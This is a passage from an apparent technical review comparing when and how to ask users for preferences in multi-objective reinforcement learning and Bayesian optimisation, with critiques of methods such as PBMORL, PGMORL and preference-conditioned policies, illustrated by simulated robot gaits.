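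The split between favoured and exploratory places also matters. Li and Guo tried four splits on three robots, and the cheetah's results hardly changed. The walker's return for speed was 1,952 with the usual 80% favoured and 20% exploratory places, but 1,388 with no exploratory places, 1,377 with half exploratory and 1,487 with four fifths exploratory. PGMORL reached 1,811, so PBMORL beats it on this objective only with the usual split. A designer can't know beforehand whether a new task will be as sensitive to the split as the walker.

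### How many questions, and how early

Asking 20 questions instead of 40 made no significant difference, so half the questions in the main experiments were probably unnecessary. Asking only 10 gave clearly worse results on some tasks, such as the walker with a preference for saving energy, but did no harm on others, such as the cheetah with the same preference.

Even 10 questions is surprisingly many for a user who cares about only one of two objectives, since a single comparison between two undominated policies shows which objective that is. The remaining questions probably keep the Gaussian process up to date, because old answers become less relevant as the robots improve. A model that assumed from the start that utility increases with the objectives might need far fewer questions.

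Li and Guo compared PBMORL with four other methods that take preferences into account, to test it against asking in advance. PBMORL beat or equalled all four in every test. On the humanoid's speed, it achieved a return of 7,638, while the best of the four achieved 4,401 and the worst 446. Li and Guo conclude that asking during training is better than asking before it, but only one of the four, MOMPO, receives the user's preference before training. META-MORL, which fine-tunes a policy, and the adaptable policy of Yang and colleagues both receive it after training, and MORAL asks during training, as PBMORL does. The four also use different learning algorithms, and a return of 446 where others reach thousands suggests that the method barely learned the task, regardless of when it received the preference.

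A better baseline would be an ordinary PPO run that trains for all 8 million steps on the objective the user cares about. The preprint compares PBMORL with seven other methods, but not with this one. RA spreads its steps over many weight vectors, and its best policy still came within 10% of PBMORL's return in eleven of the fifteen comparisons. A single run trained only on the user's objective might well match PBMORL.

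Li and Guo offer another argument against fixing the weights in advance. In their plots, the user's preset weight vector was always outside the region of interest that PBMORL eventually found. They take this as evidence that people can't choose suitable weights for a task they don't yet understand. That may be true of real users, but this simulated user cares about only one objective, so the correct weight for it is 1. If other weights led to better policies, the reason has to be in the training. For example, a robot that gets some reward for saving energy may learn steadier movements and end up faster. The best weights for training a policy can therefore differ from the weights that describe what the user wants. PBMORL can find the best training weights because it evaluates policies by their returns. PGMORL can too, because its archive keeps a fast policy whatever weights produced it.

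### A user who wants a compromise

Interleaved elicitation is easy when the user wants an extreme, because the system can't go too far. Once the first answer shows that the user likes speed, the system can keep moving the weights towards speed until it reaches the end of the range. For a user who wants the trot, the same strategy would end at the sprint. The system has to learn both what is too slow and what is too fast for that user, and a mistake in either direction can make it miss the right policy.

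Li and Guo also ran a small test with less extreme users, who give 70% of the priority to one objective and 30% to the rest. In their plots, PBMORL usually found policies that moderately favoured the preferred objective, but on the ant the policies favoured the less preferred one. Li and Guo suggest that the two objectives may interact in an unusual way or that the task may be too hard for the method. They give no distances for these users and don't compare the results with PGMORL's.

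Another test might seem to cover compromises. Li and Guo replaced the weighted sum in training with a Tchebycheff formula, which can normally reach trade-offs that no weighted sum selects. The results were similar, which they attribute to the convex fronts of these tasks. But the formula as printed scores a policy by its largest weighted return,

$$\max_i\, w_i\,\lvert J_i(\pi)\rvert,$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the return on objective $i$, instead of by its largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable return. A policy that maximises this score is always one that is best on a single objective. With equal weights, the sprint and the walk both score 4.5, the amble 3.5 and the trot only 3. If the experiments used the formula in this form, it would suit a user who wants an extreme and fail one who wants the trot.

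An informative test would take a user with, for example, equal weights on both objectives and record the utility of the best policy after every round. PGMORL would train for the same number of steps, and the same user would then choose from its front with the same number of questions. This would show whether the answers lead to the right part of the front and how much training they save. It would also remove the need to measure the average distance to an unreachable target.

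The 2026 version of *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* adds an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot. After a limited number of comparisons between pairs of behaviours, PBMORL found policies that matched human preferences, such as running like a dog. The paper's summary for general readers describes the resulting movements as more natural and energy-efficient than those from existing approaches. Running like a dog is a more realistic preference than "as much speed as possible". Most people would recognise it on a screen but hardly anyone could express it as a weight vector, so the experiment is good evidence for showing users behaviour instead of asking for numbers. However, a user could also recognise the doglike gait in a finished front if front-first training had produced one.

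### Limits instead of weights

Zeng's experiments do include a user who wants a compromise. Zeng made PGMORL interactive in a different way, using an idea from E-NAUTILUS, a method for choosing from a finished front. E-NAUTILUS starts at the worst values of all the objectives and shows the user a few points that are better on every objective. The user picks one, and the next points all dominate it and lie closer to the front, so the user makes progress by choosing a direction, without having to give anything up.

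Zeng applies this during training. After each round, the user picks a favourite among the undominated policies, and its return vector $\mathbf{z}$ sets a lower limit on each objective:

$$\ell(z_i) = z_i - \delta\sqrt{\lvert z_i\rvert}$$

The constant $\delta$ keeps the limits somewhat below the favourite's values. PGMORL still uses its prediction model to choose what to train, but only from policies that meet every limit. If the user picks the trot at (6, 6) and $\delta$ is 0.5, both limits are about 4.8. The sprint fails on energy, and the amble and the walk fail on speed, so the user's one answer excludes all three.

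This is much stricter than shifting weights. After the same comparison, PBMORL would rank the sprint lowest and might drop it, but would probably keep the amble and the walk. It ranks policies relative to one another, so there is always a top 80%. With fixed limits, every policy can fail. In one of Zeng's cheetah runs, no policy met the limits and the population became empty.

The limits make more sense on a finished front than during training. When E-NAUTILUS excludes a region, the policies in that region are already known. During training, a policy may miss a limit only because it hasn't learned enough yet. The half-trained trot at (4, 4) sets limits of 3 and 3, and the half-trained sprint at (2, 1) fails both. Users can undo their choice by picking an older policy outside the limits from the archive, but the archived sprint will not have improved since its training stopped.

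In one experiment, Zeng set target returns and counted how often each method found a policy that reached them within a fixed number of steps. The cheetah was one task. In the other, a car in a valley has to reach a hilltop quickly while using little fuel. Each method had five runs per target:

| Task and target | Successful runs with limits | Successful runs with PGMORL |
|---|---|---|
| Car, balanced | 5 | 5 |
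| Car, fast | 5 | 0 |
| Car, low fuel use | 5 | 3 |
| Cheetah, balanced | 3 | 5 |
| Cheetah, fast | 1 | 4 |
| Cheetah, low energy use | 5 | 1 |

The limits helped with three of the four one-sided targets and with neither of the balanced ones. On the car's balanced target, both methods always succeeded, but the interactive method took an average of 2.45 million steps and PGMORL 1.97 million. According to Zeng, training can reach a balanced policy by several routes, such as learning speed first and then saving energy. The limits block some of these routes because a policy that temporarily gets much worse on one objective no longer qualifies. With a one-sided target, they mostly block training that would have led away from the target.

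Five runs per target are few, but the pattern suggests that PBMORL's tests with extreme users favour interleaved elicitation. It is uncertain how far this pattern applies to PBMORL, because its softer rule allows more detours.

The cheetah's fast target is the exception among the one-sided targets. The interactive method often got stuck in a local optimum, and the simulated user kept choosing the same policy, so the limits didn't change. Zeng points out that a real user might notice the lack of progress and try another policy, and also proposes relaxing the limits automatically when the policies stop improving.

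A clear advantage of limits over weights is that a user whose robot must score at least 7 on energy can say so directly. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) separates two kinds of statement that Zeng's formula combines. Users give a hard bound that a solution must meet and a soft bound that they would like it to reach, such as an energy score of at least 7 and preferably 8. The system then asks questions to learn what the user prefers within these bounds. A second component looks for good regions the search has overlooked, so users can be more confident that they aren't missing a better solution.

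That method is for optimisation problems in which each trial takes substantial resources but returns a final result. In policy learning, checking for overlooked regions would be harder, because a region can look poor only because the system stopped training there. To find out, the system would have to continue some training outside the bounds, as PBMORL does with its exploratory places.

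## Moving a single question earlier or later in the search

PBMORL and PGMORL differ in more than when they ask for preferences, so comparing them can't show how much the timing matters. A cleaner experiment keeps the user, the question and the search method the same and changes only when the user answers. The clearest experiments of this kind come from optimisation, not policy learning.

In optimisation, a system looks for the best design, such as the shape of a rocket injector, and each evaluation gives a design's final scores. A design can't look bad merely because it needs more training, as a half-trained policy can, so these experiments leave out one of the main dangers of asking early. The rest of the problem is the same as in policy learning. An early answer can guide more of the search, but the user gives it when the system knows less about which trade-offs are achievable. The results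 apply most directly where one evaluation is a complete training run, for example when a system has time for a hundred runs to find the best reward weights for a robot.

### One pick from a predicted front

Ungredda, Branke and colleagues (2022), in *Single Interaction Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, gave their algorithm a budget of $B$ evaluations and exactly one interaction with the user. After $B-p$ evaluations, the user picks a favourite from a front. The algorithm bases its last $p$ evaluations on that choice, then returns a single design. With $p = 0$ this is front-first selection, because the user picks from the finished designs.

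The method is for problems in which each evaluation takes so long that only a few dozen or a few hundred are possible. It uses a surrogate model, made up of one Gaussian process per objective, to predict the scores of unevaluated designs. Each Gaussian process predicts a score from the design's parameters, whereas the one in GUTS and PBMORL predicts utility from a return vector. The surrogate starts from a few evaluations spread over the whole range of designs (six if a design has two parameters, ten if it has four) and improves with each new one.

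A prediction takes very little computing compared with a real evaluation, so the system can run NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm, for 300 generations on the predictions alone. The user then picks from the resulting front of up to 100 points, which are far more finely spaced than the designs evaluated so far.

Unlike Zintgraf and colleagues, Ungredda and colleagues let the user pick a point that may be impossible for any real design to reach. They accept this risk because they use the pick mainly as evidence of what the user wants.

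In the robot example, suppose the system has evaluated the sprint, the trot and the walk, and the surrogate predicts two more gaits between them, at (7.5, 4) and (4.5, 7.5). A user with a linear utility function picks the trot from these five. The trot is worth 6 and the two predicted gaits are worth $4+3.5w$ and $7.5-3w$, where $w$ is the weight on speed, so $w$ must lie between 0.5 and 0.57. This pick rules out 93% of the possible weights, and it would take at least four pairwise comparisons to rule out as many. The algorithm gets the same result by drawing random weight vectors and keeping those under which the picked point is best on the predicted front.

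To choose the next design $x$, it uses a rule called EI-UU, from Astudillo (2019), in *Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning*:

$$\text{EI-UU}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\mathbf{y}}\bigl[\max\{U(x,\theta)-u^*(\theta),\,0\}\bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ is a weight vector that fits the user's pick, $\mathbf{y}$ represents the scores that $x$ might have, and $u^*(\theta)$ is the utility of the best design evaluated so far for a user with weights $\theta$. The formula is the expected improvement that GPPE uses to choose routes, but averaged over every kind of user who might have made the same pick. Astudillo introduced the average because earlier methods treated a single estimate of the utility function as exact, which can lead to a poor design.

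Before the user picks, the average covers all weights, and the rule explores the whole front. The predicted gait at (4.5, 7.5) would then be worth evaluating, since it beats the three known gaits for weights between 0.375 and 0.5. After the pick, none of those weights remain, so the algorithm uses its last evaluations on variations of the trot that might improve on it.

### Too early and too late

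Ungredda and colleagues measured the result by its opportunity cost, the utility of the best possible design minus the utility of the one the user receives:

$$OC = U(\mathbf{f}(x^*)) - U(\mathbf{f}(x_r))$$

The tests used three artificial problems (HOLE, DTLZ2 and ZDT1) and a rocket injector design problem, where the goals are low temperatures at two places and a short distance from the inlet. The simulated users had Tchebychev utilities with random weights, and each result is an average over 20 runs.

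With 100 evaluations, asking before the end led to a significantly lower opportunity cost than asking at the end on all four problems, across a broad range of asking times. On HOLE, whose Pareto front has two separate parts, asking very early was substantially worse than waiting until the end. Asking late lost some of the benefit because few evaluations were left to use the answer.

The gain from asking before the end is clearest on HOLE, where a user who picked after 80 of 100 evaluations got a design almost as good as one picked at the end of 200. If each evaluation takes an hour, running 100 fewer saves about four days. With only 20 evaluations in total, asking before the end helped little because the predicted front was still poor. With 200, the gain was small and appeared on only some of the problems, because the finished designs already covered the front closely.

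In a further test, the algorithm received the user's exact weights instead of a pick when it asked. Asking as early as possible then worked best. Early guidance is therefore harmless in itself on these problems, and the damage comes from inferring the user's preferences from a pick when the front is poor.

Under the assumptions Ungredda and colleagues make, the information from an early pick can't be wrong, although they say it may be. Their simulated users answer perfectly, and a preference between two vectors holds whether or not a real design can reach them, so the true weights always remain among those that fit the pick. An early pick can be vague, however, and the algorithm must still use it to make the final choice.

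Suppose the user's weight on speed is 0.5 and an early surrogate predicts the trot at only (4, 4). The user picks the walk, worth 5.5, over the sprint, worth 5. This choice is consistent with any speed weight from 0 to 0.53. If the search later finds the true trot at (6, 6), the algorithm compares average utilities over that range, where the walk is worth about 7.1 and the trot 6. It therefore returns the walk, at an opportunity cost of 0.5. Asking the user again at the end would have corrected this, because the user would have chosen the trot.

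In an earlier version of the method, described in *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Ungredda, Marchi and colleagues, 2021), the user can choose again at the end unless the last evaluations found a design that beats the first choice on every objective. With a budget of 100 evaluations, the best time to ask was about 20 evaluations before the end on all three test problems. With a budget of 40, it was just before the last evaluation. The number of evaluations already made therefore seems to matter more than their share of the budget, since 80% of a budget of 40 gives the surrogate only 32 evaluations to learn from.

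Even one evaluation after the pick made a significant difference. A user's favourite usually lies between the finished designs, and a single well-aimed evaluation can add a design there.

The second look didn't make very early questions safe, perhaps for two reasons. This version turns the user's pick into one exact weight vector, a practice Astudillo warns against. Also, in the tests of when to ask, the simulated users had linear utilities, but the algorithm assumed Tchebychev ones.

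A system could also show users predictions during policy learning. PGMORL already estimates how further training would change a policy's returns, so the system could show the returns the sprint is likely to reach instead of its current (2, 1). But the user would have to judge numbers, because there is no video of a gait the robot hasn't learned yet.

### Assuming the wrong kind of user

To test how much the results depend on the assumed utility function, Ungredda and colleagues gave the simulated users linear utilities while the algorithm assumed Tchebychev ones. The designs were substantially worse, even when the user picked at the end, because EI-UU uses the assumed function to guide the search from the first evaluation. On HOLE and DTLZ2, asking before the end no longer helped significantly at any time, and it did significant harm only when the question came very early.

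In the robot example, a linear user with a weight of 0.5 picks the trot from the four good gaits. Tchebychev weights between 0.375 and 0.73 on speed would explain the same pick, so it doesn't reveal that the algorithm's Tchebychev model is wrong for this user. Suppose the search then finds a new gait at (8.5, 4.5). The user would value it at 6.5, more than the trot's 6. But the Tchebychev model scores each gait by its largest weighted shortfall from the best scores of 9 and 9, where lower is better. Averaged over the weights that fit the pick, this shortfall is about 2.0 for the new gait and 1.8 for the trot, so the algorithm keeps the trot.

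A more flexible model reduces this danger. Ungredda and colleagues let the algorithm consider both linear and Tchebychev utilities and weight each family by how well it explains the user's pick. If 2% of random linear weight vectors and 6% of random Tchebychev ones would lead to that pick, the linear family gets a weight of 25% and the Tchebychev family 75%. Picking the amble would rule out the linear family, since no weighted sum selects that gait. The trot fits both families, so picking it would rule out neither.

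Asking before the end was better on all four problems with this mixture, as it was with the correct linear model. The gain was smaller with the mixture, because an algorithm that allows for more kinds of user can't concentrate its last evaluations as narrowly. The restrictive model is therefore a risk that helps most when the designer already knows how users trade off the objectives. In *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, Wang, Branke and Poloczek look for a safer restriction. They use the fact that utility typically increases with every objective, which rules out many functions without fixing a formula.

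### Several questions in different patterns

Timing mattered much less in a study that asked several questions during the search. In *Impact of number of interactions, different interaction patterns and human inconsistencies*, Marquis, Gel and colleagues (2015) used an evolutionary algorithm that shows the user six solutions at a time and asks for the best and the worst. They concentrated these interactions at the start, in the middle, at the end or at both ends of the search. They tested the algorithm on knapsack problems with two to four objectives, scheduling and facility placement, using simulated users with linear or Tchebychev utilities. The algorithm found very good or nearly optimal solutions with a reasonable number of interactions. It was surprisingly robust to when the interactions took place and tolerated minor inconsistencies in the answers.

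This is consistent with the results for a single pick. Naming the best and worst of six solutions settles nine pairwise comparisons, and the next interaction can add nine more about better solutions. So even a pattern that concentrates questions near the beginning can make up for a vague first answer. With a single pick, the same answer has to guide the search and decide the final choice. An evolutionary algorithm on problems like these can also evaluate many thousands of solutions, so it has probably approximated the front fairly well by the time of its early questions. The Bayesian method may have evaluated only a few dozen designs by then.

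*When to Elicit Preferences in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Ungredda and Branke, 2023) compares asking questions during the search with asking them at the end. Each algorithm had a budget of 30 units, and each evaluation or pairwise question used one unit. One algorithm asked at regular intervals and another asked all its questions at the end, and both showed random pairs of undominated designs. For the same number of questions, spreading them out was only slightly better. Choosing informative pairs made a larger difference than choosing when to ask.

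A pair is informative if the answer is likely to improve the recommendation. To determine when to ask, Ungredda and Branke's algorithm calculates the expected gain in utility from the best available question and from the best available evaluation, divides each by its cost, and chooses the one with the higher result.

On a problem with a very narrow front, about four questions were enough, because users with different tastes would choose similar designs anyway. Wider fronts needed more questions. The automatic method did as well as or better than the fixed schedules at their best settings, even though it was not given the right number of questions in advance. On the widest front, though, regular questions about well-chosen pairs might have overtaken it if the test had allowed more of them. All the tests used two objectives, two design parameters and users who never made a mistake, so they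 favour a method that trusts every answer.

### Waiting until the search settles

A simpler way to time the question is to wait until the search stops changing. Duro and Saxena (2017), in *Timing the Decision Support for Real-World Many-Objective Optimization Problems*, divide the range of each objective into 20 intervals and count the solutions in each resulting cell. They compare the counts of successive generations with an entropy-based measure of dissimilarity. When the mean and standard deviation of this measure have stayed the same to two decimal places for 20 generations, they consider the search ready for the question.

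Their decision support doesn't ask a user anything. It analyses the correlations between objectives in the current solutions, works out which objectives are redundant, and gives each a weight according to how much variation would be lost without it. The experiments therefore show how fast a system's picture of the problem settles, not how fast a user's answers become reliable. Duro and Saxena compared the first generation with the one at which the search settled:

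| Problem | Objectives | Settled at generation | Weight of the top objective, first generation | Weight when settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machining aluminium | 4 | 308 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Storm drainage | 5 | 195 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Cooling steel rollers | 6 | 167 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The order of importance was the same at both times in all three problems, but some smaller weights changed a great deal. In the machining problem, the weight of tool life fell from 0.23 to 0.12. A more serious error occurred in the storm drainage problem, where the first-generation analysis treated the expected economic loss from floods as redundant because it seemed to rise and fall with flood damage. By generation 195 it no longer did, and the analysis counted the objective as essential. If the system had dropped it at the start, the user could never have expressed a preference about it.

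Asking at the first generation is an extreme case of asking too early, because that generation is random. Plots from a single run of each problem show the weights levelling off shortly before the search passes the test for readiness, which suggests that the test neither stops too soon nor wastes many generations. But Duro and Saxena acknowledge that a search can also settle because it is stuck far from the true front. Stable results therefore indicate that waiting longer won't help, but they may still be wrong. Researchers are still looking for a good test, and *Benchmarking Stopping Criteria for Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (Kitamura and Tanabe, 2026) compares the available ones.

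A system with a small budget shouldn't necessarily wait for such a signal. In the tests of the single pick, asking was most useful while there were still evaluations left, and a search may use them all before it settles. But a search that has settled on the whole front can still improve one part of it by concentrating the same number of solutions in a smaller region.

### Wishes that mislead the search

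A user can also state a preference directly, as a reference point with a desired value for every objective. Li, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Does Preference Always Help?*, compared six evolutionary algorithms guided by such a point with three ordinary ones meant to cover the whole front. With two objectives, guidance often didn't help, because two of the three ordinary algorithms covered the front without difficulty. Guidance helped more as the number of objectives grew towards ten. Across all the tests, three of the guided algorithms did better than the ordinary ones, and the other three ranked lowest.

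They then gave the guided algorithms unrealistic wishes. On a two-objective problem where lower scores are better, one user asked for (0.1, 0.1), far beyond what is possible, and another for (0.9, 0.9), which is easy to beat. If both objectives matter equally, both users should receive a solution near (0.38, 0.38). Two algorithms still found solutions in the right area. Two others reached the front but somewhat away from that area, one covered almost the entire front, and the last failed to converge well, as it usually did.

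On a problem with three objectives to be minimized, the preferred value was set to −0.2 for each, which is lower than any of them can reach. Only one of the six algorithms behaved as expected. Two spread their solutions over the front as if no preference had been given, which still leaves the user a choice. The other three ended up on an edge of the front, where a user who wanted a balance would find nothing suitable. A system that can't interpret a preference should therefore fall back on covering the front.

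Li and colleagues tested whether a user could correct such a wish, using data on 58 companies from the Shenzhen stock exchange. The objectives were a high average return, a low variance and a high skewness (a better chance of unusually large gains). A simulated investor could state a reference point three times during a search of about 60 generations. The first one was far too ambitious, and the three guided algorithms tested did about as well as their ordinary counterparts. After seeing the results, the investor lowered some expectations and later adjusted them again.

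Interaction corrected the mistake for two of the three guided algorithms, which finished with portfolios close to the final wish. The third did not recover, probably because the objectives had very different scales. The outcome was similar when Li and colleagues added two more objectives. The improvement looks larger in the plots than it was, because the score measures closeness to the current wish, and a more realistic wish is easier to approach. With three objectives, two of the ordinary algorithms also scored well by the end, so an investor who had waited might have done about as well. No run started with a realistic wish, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the first twenty or so generations of misdirected search did.

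A user's reference point can mislead a search even when it is achievable. Lu, Bian and Qian (2023), in *Towards Running Time Analysis of Interactive Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms*, proved this for searches over strings of $n$ zeros and ones, with a reference point exactly on the Pareto front. On a simple problem, however, the guided algorithm is about $n$ times faster than its ordinary version. It always keeps the solution closest to the reference point, so it needs only a small population, while the ordinary version needs at least $4(n+1)$ solutions for the corresponding guarantee.

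On a modified problem, the closer a solution's scores are to the user's wish, the further its string is from the right one. The ordinary algorithm still finds the target about as quickly as before, because it also keeps solutions that look less promising. The guided algorithm's running time grows at least in proportion to $n^{n/4}$, which is 3.2 million for $n = 20$ and about $10^{16}$ for $n = 40$. Further questions wouldn't help, because the user has already given the right answer. Lu and colleagues recommend keeping some variety in the population, as PBMORL does with its exploratory places, so that the search can reach the user's favourite by a route that at first seems to lead away from it.

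## Training one policy for every trade-off and asking afterwards

A preference-conditioned policy is a single network that takes the weights as an input and is trained on all the trade-offs. The system therefore doesn't have to choose which ones to keep training, and the user can wait until training ends to name one. This can also remove most of the extra effort of asking late, as it did for the language model that Lee and colleagues trained.

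### How one network learns many trade-offs

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced a method that researchers still use. Before each episode, the program draws a random weight vector, and the agent follows the network's current policy for those weights, apart from occasional random actions. The program stores every step in memory, with a separate reward for each objective. To update the network, it takes a batch of stored steps and pairs them with newly drawn weight vectors, regardless of which weights the agent had when it took those steps.

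Suppose one stride earns the running robot 0.09 for speed and −0.02 for energy. The stride is worth 0.079 to a user whose weight on speed is 0.9 and 0.002 to one whose weight is 0.2. The robot took the stride only once, but the network can learn from it for both users.

For each state $s$, action $a$ and weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, the network estimates a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ of future rewards, with one number per objective. After a step with rewards $\mathbf{r}$ that leads to state $s'$, the update moves this estimate towards

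$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'} \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}').$$

Earlier methods searched only for the best next action $a'$. Yang and colleagues also search the estimates for other weight vectors $\mathbf{w}'$, scoring them all with the original $\mathbf{w}$. Suppose the network has learned to sprint from training with a speed weight of 0.7 but still selects the trot at 0.9. Because the sprint is also better at 0.9, the update for 0.9 uses the sprint's values. Yang and colleagues proved that, with exact updates, the method converges to the right values for every weight vector.

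One test used a tree with 64 fruits at the ends of its branches. Each fruit had different amounts of six nutrients and was the best choice for some weight vector. The network's choices fell short of the best possible utility by an average of 0.6%, compared with 1.6% for the earlier method. In a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, average utility roughly doubled, from 163 to 321. But both methods did worse on a tree with 128 fruits, so a single network can perform worse when it has to represent many different solutions.

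Not every later method reuses experience in this way. CAPQL trains on each step only under the weights the agent had at the time. Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025) added reuse to CAPQL in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They store extra copies of each step under similar weight vectors. At the end of an episode, they add copies under a vector that matches what the agent achieved, so a run that turned out fast but wasteful also becomes an example for users who want speed. With 300,000 training steps on each of six simulated robots, average utility rose on four and hardly changed on the other two. The largest gain was on the humanoid, from 323 to 1,613.

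*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a risk of relabeling copied steps with the weights that match the outcome. An unskilled hopping robot falls over within a few dozen steps whatever weights it receives, so its early episodes all achieve much the same trade-off. If the program replaces the requested weights with ones that match that trade-off, the network trains on a small cluster of weight vectors and never learns the rest. Shianifar and colleagues keep the original steps alongside the copies, which should limit this problem.

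A different problem with weighted sums is that the best policy can change abruptly as the weights change. At a speed weight of 0.625, for example, the running robot switches straight from trotting to sprinting. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) replace the weighted sum with a smoothed Tchebycheff utility in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*. They proved that, for finite problems, each weight vector then has exactly one best return vector, which moves only a little when the weights change a little. A user who turns a dial would therefore move gradually along the whole front. However, some of the points in between are averages over randomised behaviour, so they don't help the user whose robot must last through every shift.

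### The case for waiting

Epidemic policy is a case where a user might want the whole front first. After Belgium's first wave of COVID-19, experts had to work out how to lift a strict lockdown. In *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning*, Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a simulation that experts had used to study this question. Every simulated week, the policy sets the share of normal contacts allowed at school, at work and in leisure time. Its two objectives are to keep infections or hospital admissions low and to make people miss as few contacts as possible.

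The network takes a desired result as input instead of weights, along with the number of weeks remaining. The desired result could be a number of hospital admissions and a number of missed contacts. Each week, the network subtracts what has already happened from this target. It learns from its own simulated runs by recording each run's result and practising the same actions with that result as the target. Reymond and colleagues report that it correctly learned to ease the restrictions when hospital admissions were low enough.

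A front like this has three advantages over a policy trained for one government's wishes. Another government that weighs the same two objectives differently can use it without more training. If priorities change after a month, the same government can choose a different point. And before they decide, ministers can see how many missed contacts it takes to prevent one more hospital admission. Reymond and colleagues emphasise the last advantage, because someone who lets an expert combine the objectives into a single score beforehand may never learn of a solution they would have preferred.

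### Does a shared network serve each user well?

Serving many users with one training run is an advantage only if each of them gets a good policy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, tested this on a humanoid robot. In one task the robot gets up from the floor and stays standing, and the user chooses between saving energy and withstanding pushes. The network contains five smaller ones, and the weight vector determines how much each contributes. The results for one trained policy at five settings, with a policy from an earlier method for comparison, were:

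| Weight on saving energy | Weight on withstanding pushes | Energy used | Still standing after strong pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 463 J | 62% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 481 J | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 518 J | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 583 J | 92% |
| 0 | 1 | 666 J | 97% |
| Earlier method, no choice of weights | | 550 J | 69% |

With equal weights, the robot beats the earlier method on both objectives. In a second task, walking, the same approach let users choose average strides from 0.42 to 0.79 metres, but longer strides made the robot drift further off course after a push. Li and colleagues also trained separate policies for fixed weights and found that the shared policy performed about as well at those weights. Each policy took 12,000 training iterations on a single consumer graphics card. If the shared policy takes no more training than one fixed-weight policy, there is no break-even number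 of users, because asking after training requires no extra training even for the first user. Li and colleagues caution that their design mainly suits tasks with two objectives.

Adam and Schmidtner (2026) got a similar result with traffic lights. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, they used the method of Yang and colleagues to train a single controller that balances delays to buses against delays to all traffic. At each of three intersections, this controller trained for 500,000 steps, while eleven controllers with fixed weights trained for 5.5 million steps in total. The single controller's overall coverage of the trade-offs was slightly better than that of the eleven at all three intersections.

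Even when coverage is good, the shared policy and the specialist can behave differently at a given weight. At the Chicago intersection, with a weight of 0.3 on buses, the shared policy delayed the average bus by 36 seconds and other vehicles by 57. The specialist for that weight delayed buses by 48 seconds and other vehicles by 52, so car drivers would prefer the specialist. The specialists used a different learning algorithm, which may explain the difference.

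*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) shows a clearer loss. It trained a robot to find its way through simulated houses using a camera. In one task, the robot had to get as far as possible from its starting point. A specialist policy trained to put time first took 57 steps on average, while the shared policy with the same priority took 66. In another task, finding an object, the shared policy matched or beat the specialists on four of five objectives. On the fifth, exploring the house, the specialist scored nearly three times as high, but few users would want it because it found the object in only 20% of episodes, compared with 68% for the shared policy.

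Sharing one policy across preferences can even help a user with an extreme preference. According to *PROMO* (2026), which presents a preference-conditioned method for four-legged robots, the shared policy learned to stay up for a whole episode after 550 to 650 training steps, while a policy specialized in saving effort needed 1,700 to 1,900. Saving effort gives a robot little reason to discover walking, but the shared policy could learn it from the other objectives. Episode length doesn't show how efficiently either robot walked.

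Some of the remaining weakness may come from how these networks learn. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to adding up the objectives too early. If speed and energy are weighted equally, and an action is as good for one as it is bad for the other, its two learning signals cancel and the network learns nothing from it. The paper reports that 50–65% of the signal cancelled in every update, and concludes that this did more harm than any lack of network capacity. If that is right, better training could remove much of the weakness without a larger network.

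For a single user and a fixed amount of training, focusing on that user's preferences can still work better than training for every trade-off, as PBMORL's results against the network of Yang and colleagues suggest. But a system that asks afterwards can also focus on those preferences, by continuing to train the shared policy at the weights the user chose. It then starts from a policy that already works.

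### Changing one's mind

A shared policy can respond at once when a user's preferences change. Li and colleagues switched the weights on the humanoid's objectives from one extreme to the other while it was moving, and it changed its behaviour without falling. Adam and Schmidtner designed their controller to allow such changes because a transport agency's priorities vary with the time of day and during disruptions.

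However, changing the weights doesn't always change the trade-off as intended. At the Chicago intersection, raising the weight on buses from 0.5 to 0.7 delayed other vehicles by seven more seconds without making the buses any faster. On average, about three of the eleven settings there gave a combination of delays that no other setting improved on, compared with about seven in New York. The specialist policies did no better, so sharing one policy across settings is probably not the cause. Still, an operator who changes the weights should check the resulting delays and not rely on the weights alone.

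Users can also change their minds in ways that no setting covers. On the Belgian front, a missed contact counts the same whether it would have taken place at school, at work or in a bar. If a government later decides to protect schools above all, no policy on the front will have been trained for that purpose, and the government will need a new objective and a new training run. Interleaved elicitation also uses fixed objectives, but a user who watches policies during training may notice that something is missing before the whole training budget is used up.

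### Seeing what is achievable

The humanoid's results show what a user can learn from a finished front. Moving from equal weights to a weight of 0.75 on withstanding pushes takes 65 more joules and raises the chance of staying up by 16 percentage points. The next increase in that weight takes another 83 joules and adds only 5 points. Many users would stop before that increase, at 583 joules, but nobody could have worked out where to stop from the weights before training.

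This is easy with five rows and two objectives. With five objectives, watching a ten-second clip for each of the grid's 10,626 weight vectors would take about 30 hours. The shared network may not take much longer to train, but the user can no longer review everything it can do. So the system has to ask questions, though a mistaken answer no longer destroys anything.

### Finding a user's weights after training

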